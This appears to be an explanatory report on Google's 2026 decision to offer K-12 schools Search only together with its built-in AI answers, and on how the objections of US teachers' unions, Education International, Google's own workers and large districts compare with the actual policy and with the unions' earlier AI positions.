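# Why US education unions object to Google's bundling of Search and AI in schools

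## What did Google announce, and what can a school still switch off?

In November 2026 Google announced new terms for the use of its search engine in K-12 schools (kindergarten to twelfth grade, roughly ages 5 to 18). It would switch off Search and its Gemini AI products on pupils' school accounts until a school administrator switched them on, and Search would be available only with its built-in AI answers. The two largest US education unions, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the National Education Association (NEA), objected. Education International, the global federation to which both belong, published their criticism on 20 November. Other critics, including New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of trying to pressure schools into using AI, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026).

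### The products and their names

Much of the dispute turns on which product is which, and Google's names do not make that easy.

Pupils reach all of these products through Workspace for Education, Google's package of school accounts and tools. It includes Gmail, Docs and Classroom, the site where teachers set work and pupils hand it in. A district (the local public body that runs a group of public schools) gives each pupil an account, and an administrator at the district or school decides which services that account can reach. Education Week (2026) reported that, by Google's count, more than 150 million students and teachers use Classroom.

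Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*, a help page for administrators, lists Search under "Additional Services", in the same entry as Google's voice assistant. Administrators could therefore already treat Search separately from Docs or Gmail, at least in principle.

Google added generative AI, software that writes new text on request, to its main search page in 2024. *Google Search*, a guide from Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, describes the two resulting features. AI Overviews are summaries drawn from several websites that appear above the ordinary list of links without the user asking for them. The user can scroll past an Overview but cannot turn it off. AI Mode lets the user ask questions and follow up on the answers in a conversation. In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 75% of American teenagers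 and pre-teens used the AI answers in search results.

AI Mode has its own tab, next to those for images and news, but PBS reported that a user who types a follow-up question under an Overview is also taken there automatically. A pupil can therefore go from a query about volcanoes to an open-ended chat without clicking the AI Mode tab.

Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and a separate chatbot that runs on them. AI Mode works much like a chatbot, but it is not the Gemini chatbot. The shared name causes a good deal of confusion, because an administrator who turns Gemini off removes the chatbot but not the Gemini model inside Search. No parent, administrator or pupil can turn off that built-in version, as Common Sense Media stressed in its advice to families about Gemini in schools.

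Two more products carry the Gemini name. Google's *AI and learning* describes Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, as a study tool that turns the user's own sources into quizzes, flashcards, audio or video. Gemini in Classroom adds AI to the site where pupils do their assignments. For pupils under 18, it offers starter prompts based on the assignment, notebooks that match the class, and study tools beside the task. Google tells administrators that to make Gemini in Classroom available, they must turn it on and then turn on the Gemini chatbot, Gemini Notebook or both.

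Guided Learning, a mode Google has built into several of these products, leads a pupil through a problem in steps and withholds the finished answer.

### The announcement of 3 November

Google made its announcement after an autumn of criticism over Gemini in schools. Until August 2026 it had allowed Gemini only for students aged 18 and over. That month it opened a Gemini tab in Classroom to K-12 pupils of all ages, who could use it to make flashcards and practice quizzes, get help with maths and writing assignments, and generate images. The tab appeared only in districts that had already given pupils the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, and it stayed off in districts that had switched Gemini off for pupils. But schools had little time to work out how to restrict or monitor it, Education Week reported, and the change contributed to a backlash among parents, educators and specialists in child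 development.

Chris Phillips, Google's vice president and general manager of education, announced the reversal in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), along with new Guided Learning features for Search and Classroom. The new controls cover Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's commitment to keep all four "entirely off" on K-12 pupils' accounts until an administrator turns them on. Phillips explained the change by saying that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms, and wrote that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers before making it.

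That account is easy to accept for the three Gemini products. Critics had complained that Google switched a chatbot on and left schools to react. Under the new default, a district that doesn't want a chatbot doesn't have to do anything. The account fits Search less well, because the default that holds back the new products also takes away a working tool that pupils already use.

A district could turn Search back on, but Phillips told the New York Times that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". Pupils at a school that has banned AI would have no access to Search and would see a message from their school saying so. His remarks appear in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026).

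In a post on X the same day, Google clarified that a school can turn Search on while leaving Gemini and Gemini Notebook off. AI Overviews and AI Mode, however, stay inside Search. Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students*, likewise reported that administrators would turn each tool on or off individually, and that a school which opts out of AI altogether would lose Search because of the AI built into it. Some of that day's coverage could be misread to mean that a district must give its pupils the Gemini chatbot to keep Search. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, wrote that schools which restrict Google's AI tools would also lose Search. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) carried a summary in which pupils could use Search only if their school system also gave them AI tools.

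A district can therefore keep Search while refusing Gemini and every other AI product that Google offers separately, but it cannot get Search's links without the AI built into Search.

Google was already bundling Search and AI, offering them only together, before the announcement. When Common Sense Media (2026) assessed Google's AI search features in July, four months earlier, its reviewers found no setting that let children use Search without AI Overviews and AI Mode. A school could disable the Search service on its Chromebook laptops, but pupils could still open Google Search in the browser unless the school also blocked google.com.

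Districts that do nothing currently get a search engine with AI in it, but under the new default they will get neither. The off switch also appears to start working, since Phillips described a pupil who sees a notice in place of the search page. Districts that had ignored or tolerated the AI in Search will therefore have to make a decision that nobody had to make before.

### How Guided Learning works in Search

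Google's response to the worry that AI does pupils' homework for them is to have the AI guide pupils through a topic instead of answering straight away. Users of the Gemini chatbot can choose this by selecting Guided Learning, while Search does it automatically when it detects that a pupil wants certain kinds of homework help. In Google's own examples, a pupil who pastes in a complex physics problem or asks for help with a book report would get questions to think about and concepts to work through before any answer.

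Google planned to pilot the feature in selected US schools later in November, gather teachers' comments and then extend it to other districts over the following months. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, wrote on 5 November that the Classroom version was already rolling out. Ross, who has advocated educational technology since the 1990s but has lately grown more doubtful about it, also pointed out that districts that opt out of the AI don't get Guided Learning either.

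Ross, drawing on press reports, described two settings for districts that turn Search on. Under one, pupils get AI Overviews and open-ended chat. Under the other, Search uses Guided Learning, which "replaces open-ended chat". It is unclear from this wording whether Guided Learning also replaces AI Overviews, which matters a great deal to a district that might accept a tutor but not a tool that gives pupils answers. Ross's advice that schools confirm these options before planning around them is therefore sound.

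Google's description suggests that Guided Learning would replace AI Overviews for some searches at most. Guided Learning starts when the software detects a certain type of homework request, so a pupil who types "capital of Mongolia" or "when do frogs hibernate" may not trigger it. Google had said that AI Overviews stay inside Search, so they will probably keep appearing for these other searches. This is an inference, and Google could decide otherwise when it publishes the details. Either way, pupils would encounter generative AI, because Guided Learning also uses it to write new prompts for each physics problem. The Guided Learning setting changes how the AI behaves but does not give a school the older search page with only links.

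### What a district gets under each choice

The choices below follow Google's announcement and clarification, with the two Search settings as Ross described them.

| The district's choice | Google Search | AI inside Search | Gemini products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything off (the default) | No; pupils see a notice that it is unavailable | None | None |
| Turn on Search with Guided Learning | Yes | Step-by-step help with homework questions in place of open-ended chat; AI Overviews probably remain for other queries | Off, unless the district turns them on |
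| Turn on Search with AI Overviews and chat | Yes | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Off, unless the district turns them on |
| Turn on Gemini products beside either Search setting | Yes | As in the setting chosen | The chatbot, Gemini Notebook or both; Gemini in Classroom needs at least one of them |

Search and the Gemini chatbot have separate switches, so a district could also turn on the chatbot and leave Search off, though there seems to be little reason to. A district cannot keep Search on and turn all AI off, which is the combination many critics want.

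### A district that bans AI

New York City, for example, has temporarily banned generative AI tools in its elementary and middle schools while it assesses their safety and writes a policy. If the ban is still in force when Google makes the change, it would apply to a sixth-grader aged 11 or 12.

If the administrator does nothing, the three Gemini products are off, as the ban requires, but so is Search. A pupil who signs in to a school Chromebook to look up the water cycle sees a notice that Search is unavailable. The pupil can still open the class assignment in Classroom and an essay in Docs, but needs another way to find sources.

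If teachers complain and the administrator turns Search on, the links return along with AI. If the district picks the fuller setting, a pupil may see a summary above the results on the water cycle, and asking a follow-up question opens a chat. If it picks Guided Learning, the pupil may get a series of prompts. How much either setting conflicts with the city's ban depends on the ban's wording. A ban on chatbots might allow a summary that a pupil never asked for, but a ban on showing pupils any generative AI would not. Because the ban stops at middle school, the city may well want Search for its high schools, and would then need different settings for different groups of accounts. Workspace lets administrators do that with other services, and there is no obvious reason why Search should differ.

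The Los Angeles school district, which put its own restrictions in place in September, has reportedly used an outside company's app to block AI Overviews on the search page (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, 2026). If the app keeps working, a district could turn on Search under Google's terms and then hide AI Overviews. But it would depend on a tool that Google does not supply and that a redesign of the results page could break. Chicago's schools instead told Google that they would rather lose Search than accept the AI, according to TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026).

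### What stays the same, and what Google left open

The change does not affect most of what schools use Google for. Pupils in districts that refuse the AI keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive, Ross noted. The new default applies to managed accounts, which a school or district creates and controls, so a pupil with a personal Google account on a phone at home can still search as before, with AI Overviews. It does not apply to teachers' accounts, since Google described it as a default for pupils.

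Schools can still allow other search engines, such as Bing or DuckDuckGo. Ross warned that a district must check what AI features the alternative has, how it handles pupils' data and whether it works with the school's other systems. Several rivals have added AI answers too, and a district that left Google over AI Overviews would gain little by moving to one with no way to switch them off.

Google's commitment is about accounts, so the new block may not stop a pupil who opens google.com without signing in to a school account. That depends on how Google builds the block and how the school has set up its devices. In July, pupils could still reach Search through the browser after a school had disabled the service. A district that wants to be certain can still block the address itself.

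The date is also less firm than much of the coverage suggests. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) gave January as the start, The New York Times reported "early next year", and Ross wrote of early 2027. But EconoTimes' *Google Makes Search and Gemini Products Opt-In for K-12 Accounts* (2026) said Google had announced no rollout date. Google itself committed only to sharing more specifics "in the coming months", before the change, so that schools had time to prepare. Early 2027 is a fair working assumption. A district that plans for the first school day of January may be preparing too soon, but counting on much more time would be unwise, because a mid-year change would catch teachers with lessons already planned around Search.

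Its reach outside the United States is just as unclear. "K-12" is chiefly a North American term, most of the reporting discusses only US schools, and Google limited the first pilot of Guided Learning in Search to them. But schools in many countries use Workspace for Education, and a default for "K-12 student accounts" could cover their students too. Education International has members around the world, so the answer matters to unions beyond the two American ones.

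Google had not changed its terms by early December. On 13 November, Carrillo (2026) reported in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* that schools unwilling to have AI Overviews would lose Search altogether. On 1 December, Merod described the same choice between Search with AI and no Search, as opposition grew among large districts. On 7 December, Altavena (2026) reported in *A big fight over a little box of text* anger and resistance from districts including Chicago and Los Angeles.

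## What did the unions say, and does it match the policy?

The NEA is the largest union in the United States, with about three million members. Most work in public schools, as teachers or as support staff such as classroom aides and bus drivers. The AFT (2026) reported 1.875 million members in September. It is strongest in big-city schools but also organises college staff, nurses and other public employees. The two unions have often competed for members, but their branches have merged in several states, and the Los Angeles teachers' union belongs to both.

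Education International is a Brussels-based global federation of education unions that together have more than 30 million members. It campaigns and lobbies internationally but does not bargain with American school districts. When it writes about a dispute in the United States, it reports what its American members have said and adds its own views, which they may not share. The most political language in this dispute is its own.

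### The article of 20 November

Education International's short article *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026) quotes each union once. It doesn't name the speakers or date the remarks, so the unions could have made them any time in the two and a half weeks after Google's announcement.

The AFT objected to an "all-or-nothing" choice while people still had serious questions about whether AI tools are safe, transparent and useful for teaching. It said it was unfortunate that Google had "prioritized its business interests over the education of our children". The union argued that Google should have worked with educators and parents to uphold privacy and make its tools safe and useful, but instead "bans access to its tools altogether". It asked the company to talk to educators and families and to adopt stronger safeguards for privacy and data protection.

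Oddly, that request does not include Search without AI. Google could satisfy it by tightening its data protection and meeting with teachers and parents, and still bundle the two products.

The NEA made a broader statement, saying that "schools should never be forced to use AI" and that educators, districts and parents should be free to decide which AI tools suit their students. It also said they should have time to make sure that the tools are useful, safe, fair and accessible, that the tools protect privacy, and that educators stay involved in how they are used. The NEA doesn't mention Google or Search in the quotation, and it doesn't reject AI. A district that studied Google's AI answers for a term and then switched them on would be doing what the NEA recommends.

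Education International warned that Google's move undermines democratic decision-making in education, that public education must not become a captive market, and that schools risk vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier would be worse than accepting its unwelcome terms. It wants decisions about AI to start from what pupils need to learn, not from the products a company offers. It filed its article under headings including "Fighting the commercialisation of education", a long-running concern of the federation.

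The AFT and the NEA may well agree with all of this. The NEA's point about the freedom to decide is close to the argument about democracy, and the AFT's complaint about business interests is close to the one about commerce. But neither quotation mentions democracy, captive markets or lock-in. Those arguments come from Education International, so it is inaccurate to attribute them to "the US unions".

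### The AFT's petition

The AFT also put its case to the public in an online petition, *Tell Google to stop forcing AI into classrooms*. The petition is undated, but its accompanying image is a screenshot from 19 November, the day before Education International's article.

The petition is much angrier than the union's quoted statement, calling Google's conduct "a shameful abuse of Big Tech's power" rather than "unfortunate". It describes the policy as a false choice, in which schools either allow Google's AI into classrooms or lose Search for their students and educators. Its evidence that the AI is harmful comes from Common Sense Media, the non-profit that assessed Google's AI search features in July. People who sign the petition tell Google that nobody should be forced to use its AI in the classroom.

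The petition is also more accurate than the quoted statement, because it specifies that a school would lose Search, while the statement refers only to Google's "tools".

### Checking the claims against the policy

Education International twice calls the policy a "reported decision" and says the criticism follows "reports" about it, which fairly warns readers that its description is second-hand. But Google's announcement and its clarification on X had both been public since 3 November, so nobody needed to rely on reports by 20 November. Google said in the clarification that the changes gave schools "more choice, not less" and that schools could turn on "one, two, or all of these services individually" (quoted in Gould, 2026, *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*).

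The press had mostly summarized the policy more briefly. CBS News ran the headline *Google will block search access for schools that ban AI use*, and *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) described an "on/off" switch for AI. Someone who read only these summaries could easily conclude that a school has to take Google's AI as a package.

Education International wrote that Google would require schools to "adopt its AI tools" if they wanted to keep its search and education services. This is imprecise, because a district that wants Search must accept the AI inside it but can refuse the separate Gemini products. "Adopt" is also a strong word, since no teacher has to plan a lesson around AI and no pupil has to start a chat. But under Google's terms, a pupil who looks something up may get an AI-written answer along with the links, and the district can't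 prevent this. That is different from making schools take up a set of AI products, though the difference won't much reassure parents who object to the exposure.

Education International goes too far in claiming that "education services" are at stake as well as Search, because a school that refuses every kind of AI can still use Classroom, Docs, Gmail and Drive. The phrase may have come from Google, whose clarification used "our education services" to mean Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search. If Education International meant the same products, it was making the trivial point that schools lose Google's AI if they refuse it. But its article also refers to Google's whole "search and education ecosystem", which most readers would take to include Classroom.

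The mistake matters because schools could refuse more easily if they stood to lose only Search. New York City's schools have 1.3 million of Google's Chromebook laptops, Gould reported, and teachers there post assignments in Classroom while pupils write in Docs. A city that lost those services mid-year would struggle to run its lessons. If it lost only Search, it would need another search engine, which would be a manageable nuisance. DuckDuckGo, a rival that offers searches without AI, told Mongelli (2026), in *Google says schools must use AI or lose search*, that it had received "an influx of administrators" asking about a switch. DuckDuckGo has an obvious interest in saying so and gave no figures, but its account at least shows that districts can look elsewhere for search while keeping the rest of Google's package.

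The AFT's phrase "all-or-nothing" is accurate about Search, because a given group of pupils either gets the links with AI or doesn't get them at all. It is wrong about Google's other products for schools, since each has its own switch. Google has softened the Search policy in two ways. A spokesperson indicated to Mongelli that administrators would still be able to turn AI features on or off for different grades or groups of students. Google has also said that both AI Overviews and AI Mode will take pupils through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers to schoolwork. Neither change gives critics the page of links without AI that they are asking for.

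Some administrators have a related complaint that the unions' quoted statements don't cover. Marlee Rice, director of technology in the South Huntington district on Long Island, told Mongelli that she wanted teachers to choose when pupils use Gemini and Gemini Notebook. As she understands the controls, once a district enables those tools, pupils can use them whenever and wherever they like. Like the bundling, this is all or nothing, but it concerns when pupils can use the tools rather than which tools come together. It may be a bigger problem than the bundling for a teacher who wants AI in one lesson and not in the next.

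The AFT's statement that Google "bans access to its tools altogether" is the least accurate of the claims, because any administrator can turn the four products on and most of the tools that schools use every day are not affected. The AFT may have been referring to the new default, and meant that Google chose to withdraw its products when it could have made them safer. The remark about throwing the baby out with the bathwater fits this reading quite well. But "altogether" would still be inaccurate, since administrators can restore access.

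On that reading, the AFT's complaint also differs from Education International's headline. In the headline, Education International accuses Google of forcing AI into schools, while the AFT, in its quotation, accuses Google of taking tools away from them. Both can be true of a bundle, because districts must accept AI or lose Search. Neither text explains this, so a reader who sees both may wonder whether the unions think Google's AI is too available or not available enough.

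The petition has a smaller error of its own. It warns that educators as well as students would lose Search, but the new default doesn't change teachers' accounts. A teacher in a district that refuses the AI could still use Search to prepare a lesson. Educators do lose a way of teaching, though, because they could not ask the class to search for something on Google.

The NEA's sentence about force is harder to fault, because it states a principle. Whether Google's policy breaches that principle depends on what counts as force. Phillips, Google's head of education, said at a press briefing that a school that wants AI off has "the choice to not have Search on at all" (quoted in Young, 2026, *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule*). Google therefore doesn't compel schools to use AI, but those that refuse it lose Search, so "pressure" would be a more exact word than "force".

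### What the unions could have said

The unions could accurately object that Google will give pupils Search only with generative AI included, so a district that has decided to keep generative AI away from its pupils must either relax that decision or give up the search engine they already use. That complaint is almost as strong as the ones the unions published.

Google doesn't dispute any of this, and Phillips said as much. The company replied that schools asked for more control and are getting it, but this doesn't address the missing option in Search.

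Some districts already disable Google's AI features, which makes the complaint stronger. New York City has disabled the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode on the Chromebooks it issues to students, Gould reported, and has asked Google to disable the AI Overviews that still appear in search results. The Three Village district on Long Island uses a separate tool to disable the AI features in Search. Deidre Rubenstrunk, the district's executive director of technology, told Mongelli that the district was worried it would lose that ability and that younger children would then encounter AI before the district had taught them about it.

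These districts keep Search on with most or all of its AI off. If Google's new terms ruled this out, the unions could say without exaggeration that the policy takes away an option districts now have. That is still only a fear, because Google told the education news site EdSurge that its approach "isn't final", according to Young, and it may still leave alone the tools that make this option possible.

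### Google's own workers ask for something more specific

On 19 November the Alphabet Workers Union also objected to the bundling of AI tools with Search, as Washenko (2026) reported that day in *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises staff and contractors at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It doesn't represent teachers and is separate from the AFT and the NEA.

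Its petition, "Let Students Search", is addressed to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet; Elizabeth Hamon Reid, the head of Search; and Phillips. More than 500 employees had signed by 25 November, according to Young, who also cited a Bloomberg count of more than 540 that included contractors. Carrillo and Schmitz (2026), in *Google employees protest AI in schools policy*, had reported more than 550 signatories on 21 November. Any of these counts is a tiny share of Google's workforce, but staff rarely campaign in public against their own employer's product decisions.

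The workers want Google to let schools turn off the AI features in Search without losing the rest of it. This is one change to one product, and anyone could check whether Google had made it. It is also the only union demand that would clearly end the bundling. The AFT asked for privacy safeguards and dialogue, the NEA for freedom and time, and Education International for democratic governance. Google could claim to provide each of those already, and it more or less makes that claim when it talks about control and feedback.

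The workers' reasons differ too. They argue that withholding Search from some pupils goes against Google's stated mission, which is to put the world's information in order and open it to everyone. The union also warned that lost business could threaten the education team's job security, since schools, teachers and parents are important customers. Rob Rose, a software engineer on that team, said that such decisions "erode the trust schools place in Google" and that the workers who build and support the products bear the consequences.

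The workers agree with the teachers about who should decide. Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and the union's president, said that teachers should decide how and when their classes use AI, and not "the executives who stand to profit from its expanded use". She declared solidarity with the teachers' unions that had been "sounding the alarm". The union asked for the AI to be separated from the links but, in the statements Young reported, didn't explain how engineers would do it. So the petition isn't quite expert evidence that Google could separate them, even though some of the people who signed it presumably know how Search works from the inside.

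### New York, Los Angeles and California

The dispute has centred on the country's two largest school districts, but their teachers' unions have not been the most vocal participants.

The United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City branch, seems to have made no prominent statement of its own about Google's policy. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, had joined the AFT and Microsoft in September to announce a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools, according to the AFT (2026). The standard helps to explain why the AFT's complaint about Google dwells on privacy. The public criticism in the city came instead from the mayor, parents' groups and a member of the panel that votes on school contracts. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) reported that about 50 people rallied outside Google's New York offices on 11 November. It lists Class Struggle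 Education Workers and several parents' campaigns among the groups present, but not the UFT. Similar rallies took place in other cities that day, and Carrillo and Schmitz counted six cities in which parents and educators had protested.

The sharpest criticism from Los Angeles came from Kelly Gonez, a school board member. At a meeting on 13 November, she called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage", Merod reported. She suspected that the timing was deliberate, because the announcement followed restrictions on AI by the country's two largest districts. Google says it was responding to schools that wanted more control, and the order of events fits either explanation. Gonez is an elected official who represents the employer, so her remark should not be counted as a union's. United Teachers Los Angeles, the union that bargains with her board, belongs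 to both the AFT and the NEA, so their national statements cover it.

Teachers in California have also made a broader demand of their state. On 2 December, CalMatters' guest commentary *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) called for a moratorium on AI in schools until educators are trained and the state adopts stronger privacy protections. If the state agreed, and the pause covered AI in search results, every public school in California would face the choice that Google has so far given individual districts.

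### What the unions have not done

The AFT's petition and the two unions' quoted statements contain no threat of a lawsuit, call for schools to boycott Google, or bargaining demand. Any bargaining demand would go to the school districts that employ the unions' members, not to Google. For example, a union could ask a district for a contract clause giving teachers a say before the district switches on AI in Search. That clause would bind the district but wouldn't change Google's terms. The Alphabet Workers Union, whose members do work for Google, has also limited itself to a petition and public statements.

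## What had the unions said and done about AI before?

Both American unions accept AI in schools on conditions, and both have worked with technology companies to train teachers to use it. The AFT has tightened its conditions considerably since 2025. It also takes money from three of Google's competitors, as its critics have pointed out.

### The AFT's training academy

In July 2025 the AFT announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, which offers teachers free training in AI. Its corporate partners are Microsoft, which competes with Google in school software and search, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The companies pledged $23 million over five years, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025). OpenAI said it would contribute $10 million of this, including $2 million in engineering help, computing access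 and technical guidance. CBS News reported that some of the companies' money would also go towards training centres elsewhere in the country, due to open in 2030.

The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, about one in ten US teachers, at a cost to the companies of less than $60 per educator. There seems to be no public count of how many have finished the training.

The AFT's executive council endorsed the project on 22 July 2025. Its resolution, *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, reserved the role of "lead educational voice" for the union and promised educators strong representation on the academy's decision-making bodies. Education Week (2026) reported in March that, in practice, teachers train other teachers with limited support from the developers.

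The AFT now demands more of the companies, but the funding terms appear unchanged. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) described the same five-year, $23 million partnership in September, and the AFT still named all three companies as founding partners in November.

### Stricter limits in 2026

In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, proposed that schools keep pupils off screens until third grade (about age eight), with exceptions for needs such as disability. She wanted no "student-facing" AI in elementary schools, meaning tools that pupils use themselves, such as digital tutors. Older pupils would use AI only under a teacher's supervision, and nobody under 16 would use companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships. "I am not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks," she said, as quoted in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks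 ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026).

Delegates at the AFT's convention adopted most of this as union policy on 18 July. Their resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also commits the union to oppose "unnecessary, unsafe or untested" AI systems that employers adopt without consultation, and to defend workers who refuse to use them. It calls for research free of industry funding, but the same delegates voted to promote the industry-funded academy as a trusted source of training and research. These two positions are in tension, though they are compatible if the academy's research isn't the only research.

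In its November statement, the AFT left the argument about democracy to Education International. But the delegates had already declared in the resolution that schools must remain "democratic public institutions" and must not become laboratories for testing unregulated products.

The AFT said in September that two large districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had adopted frameworks similar to Weingarten's. New York's restrictions last a year and, by Sparks's account, cover most high schools as well as the lower grades. The union wants credit for these policies, and other groups also campaigned for them, but the AFT helped make the case for the kind of ban that will cause a district to lose Google Search under the new terms.

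### A privacy standard that leaves out search

The AFT's main achievement with its funders is a contract that sets a privacy and safety standard. Microsoft signed it with the academy on 9 September, and on 10 November, a week after Google's announcement, the AFT (2026) and its New York branch announced that Anthropic had signed too. Weingarten had said in September that talks with OpenAI were continuing.

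The standard bars companies from selling pupils' or teachers' data and, with a narrow exception for safety, from training AI models on it. Companies must notify schools of new features and give schools control over them. They must also let schools export their data, which would make it easier to change supplier.

The Microsoft terms become enforceable once a district writes them into its own contract, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's terms apply automatically to its existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, its product for educators, according to *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

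Outside critics found the standard useful but too weak. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against commercial pressure on children, said that the Microsoft deal placed "an unfair burden on schools" and that legislators should have set rules for the whole industry, Common Dreams reported. Sparks pointed out that companies may still use data about how people use the tools to improve their products, as long as they first remove identifying information. AI models can often work out who someone is from scattered details, though researchers haven't yet tested this on pupils' data.

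The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) defines the products it covers as generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education, and it expressly excludes general-purpose search. This is the standard's most important limit for the dispute with Google.

If Google signed the same text, it would probably cover Gemini in Classroom but would not cover AI Overviews. The detailed rules the AFT negotiated for AI in schools therefore don't cover the product it now objects to. Guided Learning in Search might be arguable, since Google built it for homework. The exclusion would also apply to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, if the version Microsoft signed has the same wording.

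### What the NEA wants before schools adopt AI

The NEA set out its position two years earlier. Members had raised AI so often at its 2023 assembly that the union's president, Becky Pringle, set up a task force. The task force held an open hearing on its draft policy statement in June 2024 and recommended changes in response, according to the NEA's *Proposed Policy Statement On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024). Delegates approved the resulting statement on 4 July at an assembly of nearly 7,000 educators, the NEA (2024) announced.

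The NEA's most demanding condition is that schools should adopt an AI tool only once data show that it works and suits the people who will use it. The union accepts AI data as one factor in decisions such as grading, placement, discipline and staff evaluation, but wants human professional judgment to come first.

Education Week (2024) reported that the policy also covers data protection and AI's environmental impact, and rejects the use of AI to replace educators. Tech & Learning's *The NEA Has Adopted A New Statement On AI in Education* reports that the NEA compares fair access to AI with fair access to the internet. This concern about access suggests that the union sees a place for AI in schools.

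NEA delegates considered further proposals on AI at their 2025 assembly, but the 2024 statement still seems to be the union's main policy. The Independent reported that the NEA has also set up a training partnership with industry, which aimed to reach at least 10,000 members in a school year. Both unions insisted that educators design and lead the training, that it include several companies' tools, and that the unions own the materials.

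### Education International's position

Education International, too, accepts AI conditionally. According to Education International (2024), its 2024 world congress in Buenos Aires resolved that where new technologies help the profession, "we can support these technologies". The congress wanted AI to complement teachers' work without replacing them, and passed a separate resolution on data collection and privacy. The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE), the federation's European arm, then built these resolutions into its own policy. ETUCE (2024) also cites principles on AI that Education International had drawn up with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

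Education International is firmer in its opposition to commerce in education, and it runs a campaign called "Students before profit". But when the AFT launched its academy with $23 million from three AI companies, Education International reported the news warmly, describing the "state-of-the-art facility" in New York and the free training for members. Sixteen months later it warned that public education must not become captive to commercial ecosystems. A critic could consistently accept teacher training and reject product bundling, but the federation seems less troubled by money from technology companies when a member union controls how it is spent.

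### Does the money discredit the AFT?

The AFT takes money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves it open to an obvious objection when it accuses Google of putting business first. Critics had made much the same point about its dealings with those funders. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to union leaders in general, objected in *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) that the union had signed its standard with a company that pays for its academy. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, who criticise technology in schools, argued that AI models benefit "only a handful of powerful companies", in a passage quoted by firstfish in *An Uncomfortable Union*. These critics wanted the AFT to keep its distance from the whole industry, and none of them was defending Google.

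The AFT anticipated the complaint in a message to members at the academy's launch. It acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about technology companies in education, but said AI was already in schools and educators should shape its use so that it was not "simply imposed on them". In May 2026 Weingarten said the companies had "kept their promises" to stay out of the training curriculum, but had been slower to accept the union's privacy standards because they would have to change their products.

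Weingarten's assurance about the curriculum is hard to check from outside, so the union's conduct is better evidence. Since taking the money, the AFT has called for taxing large technology companies and keeping student-facing AI out of elementary schools. According to the AFT, Weingarten asked the US Treasury secretary in September to investigate the financial risks of the AI industry's debt-fuelled expansion. The union's funders presumably disliked these actions, which count strongly against the idea that they bought its silence.

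It leaves open whether the AFT treats them more gently than it treats Google. A tax or a ban on AI in elementary schools would affect the whole industry, while the November petition targets one company. A fairer test would be how the AFT responded if Microsoft added AI answers to a search service that schools relied on and refused to separate the two. Nobody can say whether the AFT would petition against Microsoft in that case.

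The funding is therefore a reason to be careful with the AFT's judgments about particular companies, including Weingarten's description of the Microsoft agreement as "iron-clad". It matters much less to the complaint about Search, because Google confirms that schools can't have Search without its AI. Google employees and Chicago's school district also object to the same terms, and neither depends on the AFT's funders for its case.

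Education International's endorsement of the complaint by Weingarten's union shouldn't count as a separate judgment. Weingarten had a seat on the federation's executive board, according to Education International's report of its 2024 congress.

### How the November requests compare

Most of what the unions asked of Google follows from their earlier policies, but the AFT left out its most relevant condition.

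| Condition | Earlier position | What the unions said in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Educators have a say | The AFT opposed adopting untested AI without consultation; the NEA wanted educators involved | The AFT asked Google to work with educators and families; the NEA wanted them and districts free to decide |
| Evidence comes first | The NEA wanted data on whether a tool suits its users and works | The NEA asked for time to check that tools are useful and safe |
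| Pupils' data is protected | The AFT's standard bars training on pupils' data and selling it | The AFT asked for stronger safeguards but, in the quoted statement, did not mention its standard |
| Access is fair | The NEA compared access to AI with access to the internet | The NEA wanted tools to be fair and accessible |
| Young children do not use AI | The AFT opposed student-facing AI in elementary schools | The AFT's quoted statement does not mention it |

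The NEA has been the more consistent of the two unions. Its November statement is close to a summary of its 2024 policy. Under that policy, a district should hold off on AI Overviews until it has evidence that they work for its pupils, but Google's terms would require it to do without Search while it waits. Waiting conflicts somewhat with the NEA's concern for fairness, because pupils in a cautious district would lose a tool that pupils elsewhere still have.

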